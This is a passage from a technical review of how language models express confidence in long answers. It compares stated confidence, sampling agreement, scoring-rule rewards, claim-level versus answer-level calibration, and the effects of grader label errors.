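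The largest model tested had 52 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, its scores for its own answers were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5. Adding 20 examples made the scores fairly well calibrated but improved AUROC less. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less so for long answers such as computer programs. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models.

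Most companies now train their models further on human ratings of answers, which can make the models' probabilities overconfident. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) therefore asked such models to write a probability next to each answer. The table gives ChatGPT's expected calibration error (ECE) on trivia, school science and questions about common misconceptions.

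| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| One guess with a stated number | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Four guesses, each with a stated number | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

Asking the model for several guesses helped most, perhaps because it makes the model consider alternatives. Reasoning step by step before giving a number didn't help. The stated numbers were better calibrated than agreement, but on trivia and science they separated right answers from wrong ones only about as well as agreement did. Tian and colleagues measured this separation by the accuracy of the answers that remain as a program drops the least confident ones. On trivia, a single guess with a stated number scored 0.879 and agreement scored 0.869. On science, the scores were 0.744 and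 0.752.

### Later tests on long answers and harder questions

Stated confidence is much worse than agreement between sampled answers at ranking the parts of a long answer by factuality, unless the model has been trained for the task. *LOVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scored single sentences that Llama 3 8B wrote about people and about topics from chatbot conversations. The rank correlation with factuality was below 0.2 for both ways of asking the model for its confidence, but above 0.55 for LUQ, which compares sampled answers.

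The difference is less clear for whole answers to hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 difficult science questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated numbers and 0.19 for the probability of "True", but with so few questions these differences could be due to chance. On 50 competition mathematics problems, the program could extract a stated number in only three cases.

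*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) also found that some models often fail to give a usable confidence number. After one rewording of the prompts, Mistral 7B almost never gave one on three of five datasets. In one comparison, the numbers that models did give were on average 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Overconfidence was worst when the model was often wrong and its word probabilities were spread over many options.

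### Which rewards favour an honest number

Training can improve stated confidence, but the result depends on what the training rewards. Suppose a claim has a probability $q$ of being true, and let $z$ be 1 if it turns out true and 0 if not. The model states a confidence $p$ and receives a reward of $1-(z-p)^2$. Its average reward is

$$q\bigl[1-(1-p)^2\bigr] + (1-q)\bigl[1-p^2\bigr] = 1 - q(1-q) - (p-q)^2$$

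Only the last term depends on $p$, and it is zero when $p=q$. The honest probability therefore earns the highest average reward. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

If the reward is just $z$, its average is $q$ whatever confidence the model states. This reward encourages true claims but does not correct overconfidence. The table shows the average reward for a claim with a 60% chance of being true, under these two rewards and two others.

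| Stated confidence | Correctness only, $z$ | Linear, $1-\lvert z-p\rvert$ | Squared, $1-(z-p)^2$ | Logarithmic, $z\ln p+(1-z)\ln(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.67 | −0.87 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | **0.76** | **−0.67** |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.67 | −0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 | −1.85 |

The linear reward encourages exaggeration because its average keeps rising as the stated confidence approaches 1. The logarithmic reward, like the squared reward, is proper, but it penalises near-certainty about a false claim much more heavily.

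### LoVeC: a score after every sentence

Zhang and colleagues developed LoVeC, a method that trains models to rate their confidence with a whole number from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. They chose to score sentences instead of claims to avoid the extra step of splitting the text into claims. They tested the method on two tasks. In free-form tagging, the model writes the answer and the scores together. In iterative tagging, it scores the sentences of a fixed answer one by one, so different methods can be compared on the same text.

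The training prompts asked about things that came up in real chatbot conversations. After a round of imitation to teach the format, the researchers used one of two methods:

- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several scored answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A copy of the model checks each sentence against web pages and gives it a factuality $f_i$ from 0 to 1.
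- DPO (direct preference optimization) learns from pairs. Both versions contain the same sentences, but one has the fact-checker's scores and the other has random wrong scores. Training makes the first version more likely.

For an answer with $n$ sentences and confidences $c_i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the GRPO reward for confidence is

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1+\frac{f_i\ln c_i+(1-f_i)\ln(1-c_i)}{R_{\max}}\right)$$

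Here $\lambda$ and $R_{\max}$ only set the scale. The reward is highest when $c_i=f_i$. Smaller rewards for format and informativeness help keep the answers useful. In a comparison of linear, squared and logarithmic rewards, the logarithmic one worked best. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the logarithmic reward being a proper scoring rule. But the squared reward is also proper, so the logarithmic reward probably did better than the squared one because it penalizes confident errors more heavily.

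These are the results for Llama 3 8B on fixed answers (a lower Brier score is better).

| Method | Brier, chatbot topics | Brier, biographies | Correlation, chatbot topics | Correlation, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True", untrained | 0.238 | 0.197 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Stated score, untrained | 0.203 | 0.212 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| LUQ (agreement among samples) | 0.145 | 0.200 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
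| LoVeC, imitation only | 0.091 | 0.166 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.057 | 0.085 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Training greatly improved the stated scores, even on biographies, which weren't in the training data. Compared with LUQ, though, the gain is mostly in calibration, and the ranking is only slightly better. LUQ had no labelled examples to learn the right scale from, so rescaling its scores on the same data might remove much of the gap.

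LoVeC has a clearer advantage in speed. It processed 792 prompts about 20 times faster than LUQ. Combining the two raised the rank correlation by about 0.05, so samples still add information. (*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* also combines stated and sampled confidence.)

A score for a whole sentence doesn't show which of its claims is doubtful. If a sentence says that the Eiffel Tower is made of iron and opened in 1887, only the year needs checking. A reader can't tell this from a score of 5, which could mean that half the sentence is wrong or that the model is unsure about all of it.

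### CURE: a confidence for every claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, avoid this problem by having the model list its claims before it writes the answer. In their method, CURE, the model first reasons about possible claims and gives a confidence for each. In their example, the model writes that it can't verify a date and gives that claim 0.3. It then lists every claim in a second block, with a confidence between 0 and 1.

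Training has three stages:

1. **Format.** Llama 3.1 8B writes examples in this format, and VeriScore checks the claims. A larger model corrects the confidences to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. The model learns to imitate these examples. GRPO then rewards it for claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with its reasoning.
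2. **Calibration.** The larger model corrects confidences that don't match the evidence but leaves the claims alone. DPO trains the model to prefer the corrected version.
3. **Factuality.** GRPO rewards true claims, with a charge $\varepsilon$ for each claim made:

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{N}(z_k-\varepsilon)$$

With $\varepsilon=0.6$, a claim raises the average reward only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. An output that breaks the rules from the first stage gets −1. This reward depends only on correctness, so Liu and Wang exclude the confidence numbers and the reasoning about them from the update.

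Another experiment trained correctness and calibration together by adding the squared-error reward to the factuality reward. Honest scores should still have earned the highest average reward, but about 95% of the model's scores ended up above 0.9. The sizes of the rewards help explain this. If a claim has an 84% chance of being true, stating 0.95 instead of 0.84 lowers the average reward by only 0.012. Replacing a false claim stated at 0.95 with a true one stated at the same score raises the reward by 1.9. GRPO compares whole outputs containing different claims, so the large differences due to correctness obscure the small ones due to honesty.

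The next table compares CURE with L2RF, an earlier method that rewards factuality, and with the original Llama model, whose confidences come from word probabilities.

| Test | Accuracy, L2RF | Accuracy, CURE | AUROC, original model | AUROC, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 77.1% | 84.4% | 0.541 | 0.667 |
| LongFact | 79.4% | 90.2% | 0.591 | 0.669 |
| Biographies | 47.1% | 65.9% | 0.691 | 0.676 |

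CURE's claims are more often true, but its confidences are only moderately informative. On biographies, CURE was worse calibrated than the original model, with an ECE of 0.189 against 0.124. Liu and Wang attribute this to the original model's uniformly low confidences, which happened to match its low accuracy. That may explain the ECE, but uniform scores would give an AUROC near 0.5, not 0.691.

The accuracy comparison may also be slightly uneven, because VeriScore extracted the claims from the other methods' answers, while CURE supplied its own list. Different ways of splitting text into claims can change the share that are true.

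The calibration stage had mixed effects too. On FactBench it raised AUROC from 0.605 to 0.648 but left ECE almost unchanged and worsened the Brier score. On biographies it lowered ECE from 0.438 to 0.195. Unlike the squared-error reward, DPO on corrected confidences doesn't guarantee that the model does best by reporting its honest probability.

When the model answers a question, a program keeps only the claims with a confidence of at least $\tau$. A further prompt is used to combine them into a coherent answer that shows each claim's confidence beside it. Raising $\tau$ makes the answer more accurate but less complete, and an operator can change $\tau$ without retraining the model. With $\tau=0.7$, the Eiffel Tower answer would lose the wrong year and keep only the three background claims, which are true but don't answer the question.

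### Marking reasoning steps as reliable

A rough label may be enough for a model to choose what to include. Calibration-Aware Generation, the method in *Only Say What You Know*, teaches a model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and then base its answer on the reliable steps. A step can contain several claims, so the label doesn't identify which claim is doubtful.

For each training example, VeriScore calculates the share of supported claims in each step, and a threshold converts this share into a label. GPT-5 then rewrites the original answer, removing or softening content from unreliable steps. In a check of 1,000 examples, rewriting raised the average factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model trained on these examples learns to produce the reasoning, labels and rewritten answer in one pass.

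This raised the combined VeriScore, which increases with both accuracy and the number of supported claims. Averaged over five tests, the score rose from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67.5 to 73.1 for Qwen3 14B. The labels account for part of the gain. On biographies, Qwen3 14B scored 43.5 before training, 48.1 after training without the labels and 54.7 after training with them.

Another experiment changed the reliability labels at random to test whether the model uses them. Marking unreliable steps as reliable made answers longer, and marking reliable steps as unreliable made them shorter. The labels therefore affect what the model writes, although length doesn't show whether the model picked the right claims.

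### Do models express doubt where their knowledge ends?

A model could express a suitable amount of doubt overall but attach it to the wrong claims. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with about 4,000 requests for long answers about people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. Each request lists the facts to include, such as a film's director and running time, so that a model can't leave out the hard ones.

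In the test, the model first answers a short question about each fact five times. The fact counts as unknown to that model if all five answers are wrong, and as known otherwise. The model then writes the long answer, with an instruction to express uncertainty about anything it is unsure of. GPT-4o labels each fact in the answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

The ten models, all from 2023 and 2024, expressed uncertainty about very few of the facts they didn't know, from 0.8% for Llama 3 70B to 6.0% for GPT-4. Unknown facts accounted for 13.8% of GPT-4's expressions of doubt and 41.2% of Llama 3 8B's. The published rates imply that about 15% of all the facts were unknown to GPT-4 and 38% to Llama 3 8B, so both models would have done about as well by expressing doubt at random, and Llama 3 8B's higher share doesn't show that it was better at recognizing what it didn't know.

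Yang and colleagues used DPO on long answers from other datasets to teach Llama 3 8B to express uncertainty. After training, the model expressed uncertainty about 40.7% of the facts it didn't know, up from 1.1%. The published rates imply that it also did so for roughly 17% of the facts it knew, so its doubts were no longer placed at random. But the share of known facts it stated correctly fell from 81.6% to 57.6%. The overall share of facts that it either knew and stated correctly or didn't know and expressed uncertainty about hardly changed (50.7% before training, 51.1% after).

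The test is probably too strict about some of these doubts, because it counts a fact as known even if only one of the five short answers is right. Doubt is appropriate in that case.

### Does stated confidence follow style or knowledge?

A model learns to write "I'm 90% sure" from human text that contains such phrases. A common objection is that its numbers may therefore copy how people express confidence and have little to do with the model's knowledge. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports evidence for this.

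*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) looked for phrases in a model's reasoning that predict its confidence. In one Llama model trained to reason, "perhaps" and "wait perhaps" went with higher confidence, and "calculate" and "total number" with lower. The paper concludes that phrasing matters more to confidence than accuracy does. But these are correlations, and "calculate" may just appear more often in hard problems.

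Experiments on models' internals give stronger support. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified a small group of components that raise stated confidence. When the researchers substituted other answers, these components responded in much the same way whether the answer was right or wrong. Adjusting only ten of them greatly improved calibration. The paper doesn't claim that these components are the whole mechanism, so other parts of the model may still respond to whether an answer is right.

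There is also evidence that models assess their answers before stating their confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) altered a model's internal values at different points in the text. Changes just before the answer had no detectable effect on the stated confidence, while changes just after it had a substantial effect. The stated confidence seems to come from a separate check of how well the answer fits the question. A wrong answer can also fit the question well, so this check could give high confidence to plausible errors.

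A model may also have information about whether its answer is right that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Gemma 3 4B gave top confidence to 97.7% of its answers, though only 57.2% were right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while a probe on its hidden states reached 0.837. The first attempt to train the model to state its confidence better failed because a filter had removed the questions it usually got wrong. Nearly all the remaining examples had a target of 95%, so the model could do best by always stating 95%.

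The improvement from LoVeC suggests that suitable training can connect the numbers to such information. Trained models might instead learn general signs of difficulty, such as an unfamiliar name, which is also a concern with probes. Kadavath and colleagues tested a related possibility by taking two models of similar ability that had learned from different text and training each to predict which questions it could answer. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than it predicted the other's, which general difficulty alone wouldn't explain. The effect was small and concerned whole questions, so it is only weak evidence about single claims.

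## Claim scores compared with whole-answer scores

Claim scores and whole-answer scores can be compared on how well calibrated they are, how well they rank answers, and whether they help find the errors in an answer. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Three observations on models from 2023

Yuan and colleagues made an early comparison with two sizes of Llama 2, two sizes of Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The models answered questions from ASQA and LongFact. For each answer, the researchers collected a confidence score for every claim and another for the whole answer, using stated numbers, the probability of "True" and agreement among samples.

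They observed that whole-answer confidence scores clustered near the top of the scale, as did the scores of each answer's most confident claim. Mean claim confidence was lower and more spread out. They infer that the most confident claim largely determines the model's confidence in the whole answer, which would explain overconfidence. If so, the Eiffel Tower answer would score near 1.0 because the model is sure that the tower is in Paris. But similar distributions don't show that the two scores match for each answer. The highest of twenty claim scores is nearly always close to the maximum, and a model that is overconfident for some other reason would also give whole-answer scores close to the maximum. The averages only partly support the explanation, since whole-answer confidence was higher than mean claim confidence in four of the six combinations of method and dataset and lower in the other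 two.

They also found that claim confidence varies widely within an answer, based on plots of ten answers per model and dataset. A single score can't describe such an answer well. But the variation is only useful if higher-scoring claims are more likely to be true, since random scores would vary too.

The last observation is that claim-level calibration separates models more clearly. With stated confidence on LongFact, the whole-answer calibration error was 0.142 for Llama 2 7b and 0.094 for GPT-3.5. With F-ECE, the relevance-weighted error, the figures were 0.211 and 0.086. According to Yuan and colleagues, the variance across models was nearly ten times higher at the level of claims. These are the variances they published:

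| Source of confidence | ASQA, claims | ASQA, whole answer | LongFact, claims | LongFact, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.0040 | 0.0043 | 0.0025 | 0.0006 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.0018 | 0.0000 | 0.0167 | 0.0003 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.0080 | 0.0069 | 0.0047 | 0.0014 |

The variance is higher for claims in five of the six comparisons, but it is ten times higher only for the probability of "True". The reported variance of 0.0000 can't be right, because the errors used to calculate it include 0.376 and 0.281. For the other two methods, recalculating the variances from the published errors gives different numbers but the same order. On ASQA, the claim-level error was lower than the whole-answer error in nine of ten cases with stated numbers or agreement, so the "stricter standard" that the paper describes does not mean a higher error.

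More seriously, the comparison changes two things at once, because F-ECE both uses claim scores and multiplies the target by relevance. Suppose two models each give every claim a confidence of 0.8, and 80% of each model's claims are true. If relevance is unrelated to truth and averages 0.9 in one model's answers and 0.6 in the other's, the targets are 0.72 and 0.48. F-ECE is then 0.08 for the first model and 0.32 for the second, although both are perfectly calibrated on truth. Some of the separation between models could therefore reflect how much background they write.

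### Calibration before and after averaging

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* does not weight claims by relevance, so it gives a cleaner comparison of claim scores with whole-answer scores. Seven models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families wrote biographies, answered LongFact prompts and described topics from real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked each one against Wikipedia and Google Search results.

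The study tests five ways to score a claim and then averages the claim scores to get a score for the answer. The target for an answer is the share of its claims that are true. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on biographies.

| How the claim gets its score | ECE, single claims | ECE, averaged per answer | AUROC, single claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all samples that support it | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.831 |
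| Share of support among samples that support or contradict it | 0.374 | 0.358 | 0.642 |
| Probability of "True", claim shown alone | 0.326 | 0.272 | 0.745 |
| Probability of "True", claim shown in context | 0.355 | 0.340 | 0.745 |
| The model's own rating from 0 to 10 | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.711 |

The first two methods differ only in how they treat samples that don't mention a claim. Ignoring those samples made both calibration and ranking much worse, which agrees with the earlier evidence that a claim is less likely to be true when samples leave it out.

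The study concludes that models which look well calibrated on whole answers can be poorly calibrated on single claims. For the three smaller models, whose results appear in full, the error was higher for single claims in 41 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and method. But both columns of the table use the same claim scores, and the whole-answer column averages them, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. With Mistral 7B on biographies, the probability of "True" in context had an error of 0.248 for claims and only 0.083 after averaging, so the scores must have been too high for some claims and too low for others. The error in the second row barely changes, probably because those scores are too high almost everywhere and little cancels out. Whole-answer scores do have a lower error, but that doesn't make the claim scores any safer to use.

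The study also compares Brier scores for claims and whole answers, but this comparison is less meaningful. Brier scores are lower for answers partly because an answer can be exactly half true, in which case a confidence score of 0.5 adds nothing to the Brier sum. A claim is either true or false, so a score of 0.5 always adds 0.25.

### Combining two sources of confidence

Sampling and self-assessment make somewhat different mistakes, so combining them can help. The simplest way is a weighted average of the two scores $A$ and $B$, with a weight $\alpha$ on $A$. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* proposes changing the weight according to how much the scores disagree, to $\alpha' = \alpha + \gamma(B-A)$, where $\gamma$ is a small constant such as 0.1. Substituting this into the average gives

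$$C' = \alpha A + (1-\alpha)B - \gamma(B-A)^2$$

The method averages the scores and subtracts a penalty when they disagree. If sampling gives the 1887 claim a score of 0.6 and the model's rating is 1.0, equal weights give an average of 0.80, and the penalty lowers it to 0.784.

For Llama 3 8B, combining the share of supporting samples with the model's rating gave these results:

| Score | Biographies, ECE | Biographies, AUROC | Chatbot topics, ECE | Chatbot topics, AUROC |
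|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples only | 0.100 | 0.831 | 0.111 | 0.820 |
| Rating only | 0.268 | 0.711 | 0.053 | 0.798 |
| Weighted average | 0.109 | 0.844 | 0.051 | 0.870 |
| Weighted average with penalty | 0.041 | 0.852 | 0.043 | 0.883 |

Most of the gain in ranking comes from the plain average. The penalty mainly improves calibration on biographies. That improvement is large for such a small correction, so the constants chosen on the validation data may have differed between the two methods. Choosing these constants also requires labelled claims, which sampling alone doesn't. Combining two methods of the same kind, such as two forms of self-assessment, didn't improve calibration. The scores of such methods are more strongly correlated, so the second adds less information.

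Self-assessment may become more useful as models improve. On biographies, the calibration error of self-assessment ratings fell from 0.268 for Llama 3 8B to 0.106 for the 70B version. The error for agreement among samples was 0.100 for both models.

### Ranking whole answers

For someone who only wants to accept or reject an answer, claim scores are useful only if their average predicts the answer's quality better than a single score does. The fairest test is to ask the model the same question about each claim and about the whole answer. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* allows this comparison for its three smaller models, using stated ratings and the probability of "True". Averaging the claim scores gave a higher rank correlation with factuality in 17 of 18 cases and a lower calibration error in 16. For Llama 3 8B's ratings of its biographies, the correlation rose from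 0.41 to 0.74. But better ranking didn't always bring better calibration. For Qwen2 7B on biographies, averaging raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.63 but also raised the calibration error from 0.243 to 0.407.

These tests somewhat favour claim scores because the target is an average over claims. A model judging whether a whole answer is true should answer no if one claim out of twenty is false, yet the target for that answer is 0.95. Huang and colleagues pointed out this ambiguity. A whole-answer score could do better if the target included completeness or the links between claims.

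Bouchard and colleagues used the same kind of target but compared many more scores, including several that compare whole answers with each other without splitting them into claims. The table gives the range of correlations across their five models, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none.

| Score for the whole answer | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, entailment by samples, averaged | 0.56 to 0.73 | 0.09 to 0.50 |
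| Claims, closeness in the graph, averaged | 0.57 to 0.74 | 0.14 to 0.52 |
| Claims, non-contradiction by samples, averaged | 0.36 to 0.56 | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Claims turned into questions, non-contradiction, averaged | 0.36 to 0.61 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Sentences, entailment by samples, averaged | 0.25 to 0.50 | −0.06 to 0.19 |
| Whole answers, text similarity | 0.54 to 0.67 | −0.22 to 0.21 |
| Whole answers, non-contradiction | 0.18 to 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.62 |

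The text-similarity score is BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their meaning in context. It does surprisingly well on biographies. The best claim-based score for each model was between 0.60 and 0.74, and it beat BERTScore by only 0.03 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.05 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.12 to 0.17 for the other three models.

The order changes on science and geography. Bouchard and colleagues recommend entailment against whole samples as a default, but its average did worse for all five models than checking whether whole answers contradict each other. BERTScore was close to useless. The best claim-based score still beat the best whole-answer score for four of the five models, but this comparison favors claim-based scores. The study includes 13 of them and only five whole-answer scores, so the best claim-based score is more likely to be high by luck.

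The most stable row is claims turned into questions, the method that ranked individual claims worst. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that averaging may compound errors in noisy claim scores, but this doesn't explain why the method ranks whole answers well. A possible reason is that averaging removes differences between claims in the same answer and keeps only those between answers. Samples about a chemical element can cover different true details, and entailment would then give a low average to a varied but accurate answer. Non-contradiction, whether it uses claims or questions, doesn't penalise details that the samples leave out.

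Splitting an answer into claims is therefore often worthwhile even when the decision is whether to accept or reject the whole answer, but an operator should first test the chosen score on the intended subject. The best method for ranking claims may not be the best one for ranking answers.

### Choosing a rule for combining claim scores

Bouchard and colleagues also compared several rules for combining claim scores into an answer score. The mean worked best overall, though the geometric mean and an average weighted by rank did better in about a fifth of cases. The minimum, which gives an answer the score of its lowest-scoring claim, lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

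This doesn't show that the minimum is a bad rule, because the target was the share of true claims and the minimum estimates something else. If the claim scores are calibrated, their mean is the expected share of true claims. This holds even when claims depend on each other. But someone who is copying a drug dose or a legal deadline may care about the chance that the answer contains no error at all. With calibrated claim scores $p_1,\dots,p_n$, this chance has limits:

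$$\max\Bigl(0,\;1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\Bigr)\;\le\;\Pr(\text{no false claim})\;\le\;\min_i p_i$$

For the Eiffel Tower answer, with confidences of 0.6, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, the rules give:

| Rule | Value | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.85 | for estimating the share of claims that are true |
| Minimum | 0.60 | as an upper limit on the chance that no claim is false |
| Product | 0.49 | for that chance itself, if errors are independent |
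| One minus the summed doubts | 0.40 | as a lower limit on that chance |
| Geometric mean | 0.83 | for comparing answers of different lengths when one very low score should count heavily |

Errors often come in groups. If one false premise leads to five false claims, the product of the claim scores counts the same doubt several times and comes out too low. The minimum score avoids this, but it depends on only one claim, and it tends to fall as answers get longer because more claims make a very low score more likely. A program that uses the minimum to reject answers will therefore reject long ones more often.

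None of these rules depends on which claim the person asked about. In the Eiffel Tower answer, the minimum happens to be the year's score, but it could just as well have been the name's.

### Finding the false claims in an answer

Only claim scores can locate an error within an answer, but a high AUROC doesn't prove that they do. Studies usually pool the claims from all answers before calculating AUROC, so it can be high just because claims on easy topics get higher scores than claims on hard ones.

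Suppose a model writes one biography of a famous person and one of an obscure person, with ten claims each. Nine of the claims about the famous person are true, and all ten get a score of 0.9. Four of the claims about the obscure person are true, and all ten get 0.4. The 13 true and 7 false claims make 91 pairs of one true and one false claim. The true claim scores higher in 54 pairs and ties in 33, so the pooled AUROC is (54 + 33/2) / 91 = 0.77. That is about as good as the better biography results in Bouchard and colleagues' tests. Yet the AUROC within each answer is only 0.5, because all its claims have the same score, and a single score for each whole answer would have given the same pooled result.

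*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) reports both a macro-AUROC, which pools units from all answers, and a micro-AUROC, which compares only units from the same answer. For many models, micro-AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.7, so the scores were often little better than chance at finding errors within an answer. These scores came from word probabilities, on artificial tasks described below. Scores from sampling might do better on ordinary facts, but pooled results can't show whether they do.

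The size of the scored unit also matters for finding errors. In the study by Bouchard and colleagues, the best claim-level AUROC was 0.05 to 0.12 above the best sentence-level one in every combination of model and dataset. A sentence contained about five claims on average, and a single false one was enough to fail it, so graders marked 65% to 79% of claims correct but only 35% to 58% of sentences. When a sentence has only one false claim, its score has to reflect one doubtful detail among several safe ones. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers removed subjective claims but kept every sentence.

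A claim's position can also affect its score. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* divided the claims of each answer into five consecutive parts. When models judged their own claims, their average confidence fell from the beginning to the end of the answer. Agreement among samples was lowest in the middle. The paper's explanation is that answers often open and close with general statements that many samples repeat, such as that a person is famous. If so, a high score at the end of an answer may only mean that the claim is vague.

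### Tasks with exact answers

All of these comparisons use language models to split the answers and label the claims. Amit and colleagues avoid both steps with SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), a benchmark of computer-generated tasks with exactly one correct answer each. Models multiply matrices, combine them by another fixed rule, predict the output of a program, deduce which logical variables are true, translate DNA letters into their complements, or list every word of some category in a passage. A program compares the output with the correct answer and can score small units, such as one number in a matrix, or lines, such as a whole row. The main tests cover over 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

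The results support the idea that errors spread through an answer. Models were more accurate early on, and when 15% of the earlier units were wrong, later ones were right only about half the time. To test whether the mistakes themselves were responsible, the researchers corrupted correct letters or repaired wrong ones in what the model had written for the DNA task, then had it write the next letter again. Each letter in this task depends only on the input, so an earlier mistake doesn't change the correct answer for later letters. Corrupting letters made the next one more likely to be wrong, and repairing them made it more likely to be right, though by less. The accuracy of the whole text so far mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten letters. Length also lowered accuracy, but nearly all of that effect appeared within the first 67 units. These results are stronger evidence that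 errors spread than the small effect in *IUQ*, although copying a wrong pattern of letters isn't the same as building on a false biography.

The SALT findings on unit size seem to contradict those of Bouchard and colleagues, because confidence ranked lines clearly better than small units. One explanation is that SALT counts a unit as correct only if it appears in the correct position. If a model lists the animals in a passage but skips the second one, the program marks every later animal wrong. The model can be rightly confident that "tiger" appears in the passage and still look overconfident. The gap was large for the word lists and small for DNA, which fits this explanation, but Amit and colleagues don't claim to have a complete one. The labels in SALT are exact for the task as defined, but they don't always measure what a claim score is meant to estimate.

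Amit and colleagues found that calibration was about the same for small units and lines. This suggests that small units aren't inherently harder to calibrate, and that much of the difference reported in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* comes from averaging. The evidence is indirect, because Amit and colleagues rescaled the confidence scores before measuring calibration, while *Atomic Calibration* used raw scores. The rescaling method with the lowest calibration error also made ranking worse, because it replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin, which ties all the units in that bin.

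In SALT, Amit and colleagues also compared models trained to reason before answering with versions of the same size and design that weren't. Reasoning made answers more accurate and better calibrated, but it made confidence scores worse at ranking right units above wrong ones. Higher accuracy could fully explain the better calibration. The size of the decline in ranking is unclear, because the main text gives a fall of 23.3% in AUROC and an appendix gives a median fall of about 5%. Some decline would be natural if reasoning removes the obvious errors and leaves the ones that look right.

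In SALT, word probabilities did better than stated confidence on both calibration and ranking. This may not hold for ordinary questions, where a model can phrase the same fact in many ways and its probabilities reflect the choice of words. The order of methods in SALT agreed fairly well with their order on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, but only weakly with their order on MMLU-Pro, a broader multiple-choice test.

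### When the labels are wrong

A perfectly calibrated confidence score looks miscalibrated if some of the labels are wrong. Suppose a method gives 100 claims a confidence of 0.95, and 95 of them are true. A grader mislabels 10% of claims at random. On average, the grader labels 9.5 true claims "false" and 0.5 false claims "true", which leaves 86 claims labelled true. The measured accuracy is 0.86, so the method seems overconfident by 0.09.

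In general, if the real accuracy in a bin is $a$ and the grader mislabels a share $\varepsilon$ of the claims, the measured accuracy is

$$a' = a + \varepsilon(1-2a)$$

This pulls every bin towards 0.5, so calibrated scores look too high at the top of the scale and too low at the bottom. Conversely, an underconfident method that gave those same 100 claims a confidence of 0.86 would look perfectly calibrated.

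*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses the fact that wrong labels affect only the accuracy term in the calibration error. If researchers know the average rate of labelling errors in a bin, they can correct its accuracy without identifying the wrong labels. In the example, $(0.86 - 0.10)/(1 - 0.20)$ recovers the accuracy of 0.95.

Random label errors also lower AUROC. Amit and colleagues show that when true and false claims are equally common and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong, an AUROC of $A$ moves towards 0.5 by about $\varepsilon(2A-1)$. With 10% of labels wrong, an AUROC of 1.00 drops to about 0.90, 0.80 to 0.74, and 0.70 to 0.66. The order of the methods stays the same, but better methods lose more, so the measured differences between them are smaller.

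A rough calculation suggests that grading errors explain only part of the results above. When Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel claims and sentences, it agreed with the first grader on about 91% of the claims and about 83% of the sentences. If the two graders make mistakes independently and equally often, each mislabels about 5% of claims and 9% of sentences. Correcting for these errors would shrink the average gap between the best claim-level and sentence-level AUROC on biographies from 0.086 to about 0.073, leaving most of the advantage of claims. Errors in 5% of labels can change a calibration error by at most 0.05, so they can't account for all of the 0.10 to 0.17 measured for entailment.

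Real labelling errors aren't always random, though. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found that exact matching had marked "Hazell" wrong because the reference answer was "James Hazell". Another reference answer wrongly credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, so the model's correct answer of eight was marked wrong. Correcting such labels raised measured accuracy by four points for one model and three for another, and substantially improved measured calibration. These errors all marked correct answers wrong, and many of those answers presumably had high confidence, so the models looked more overconfident than they were.

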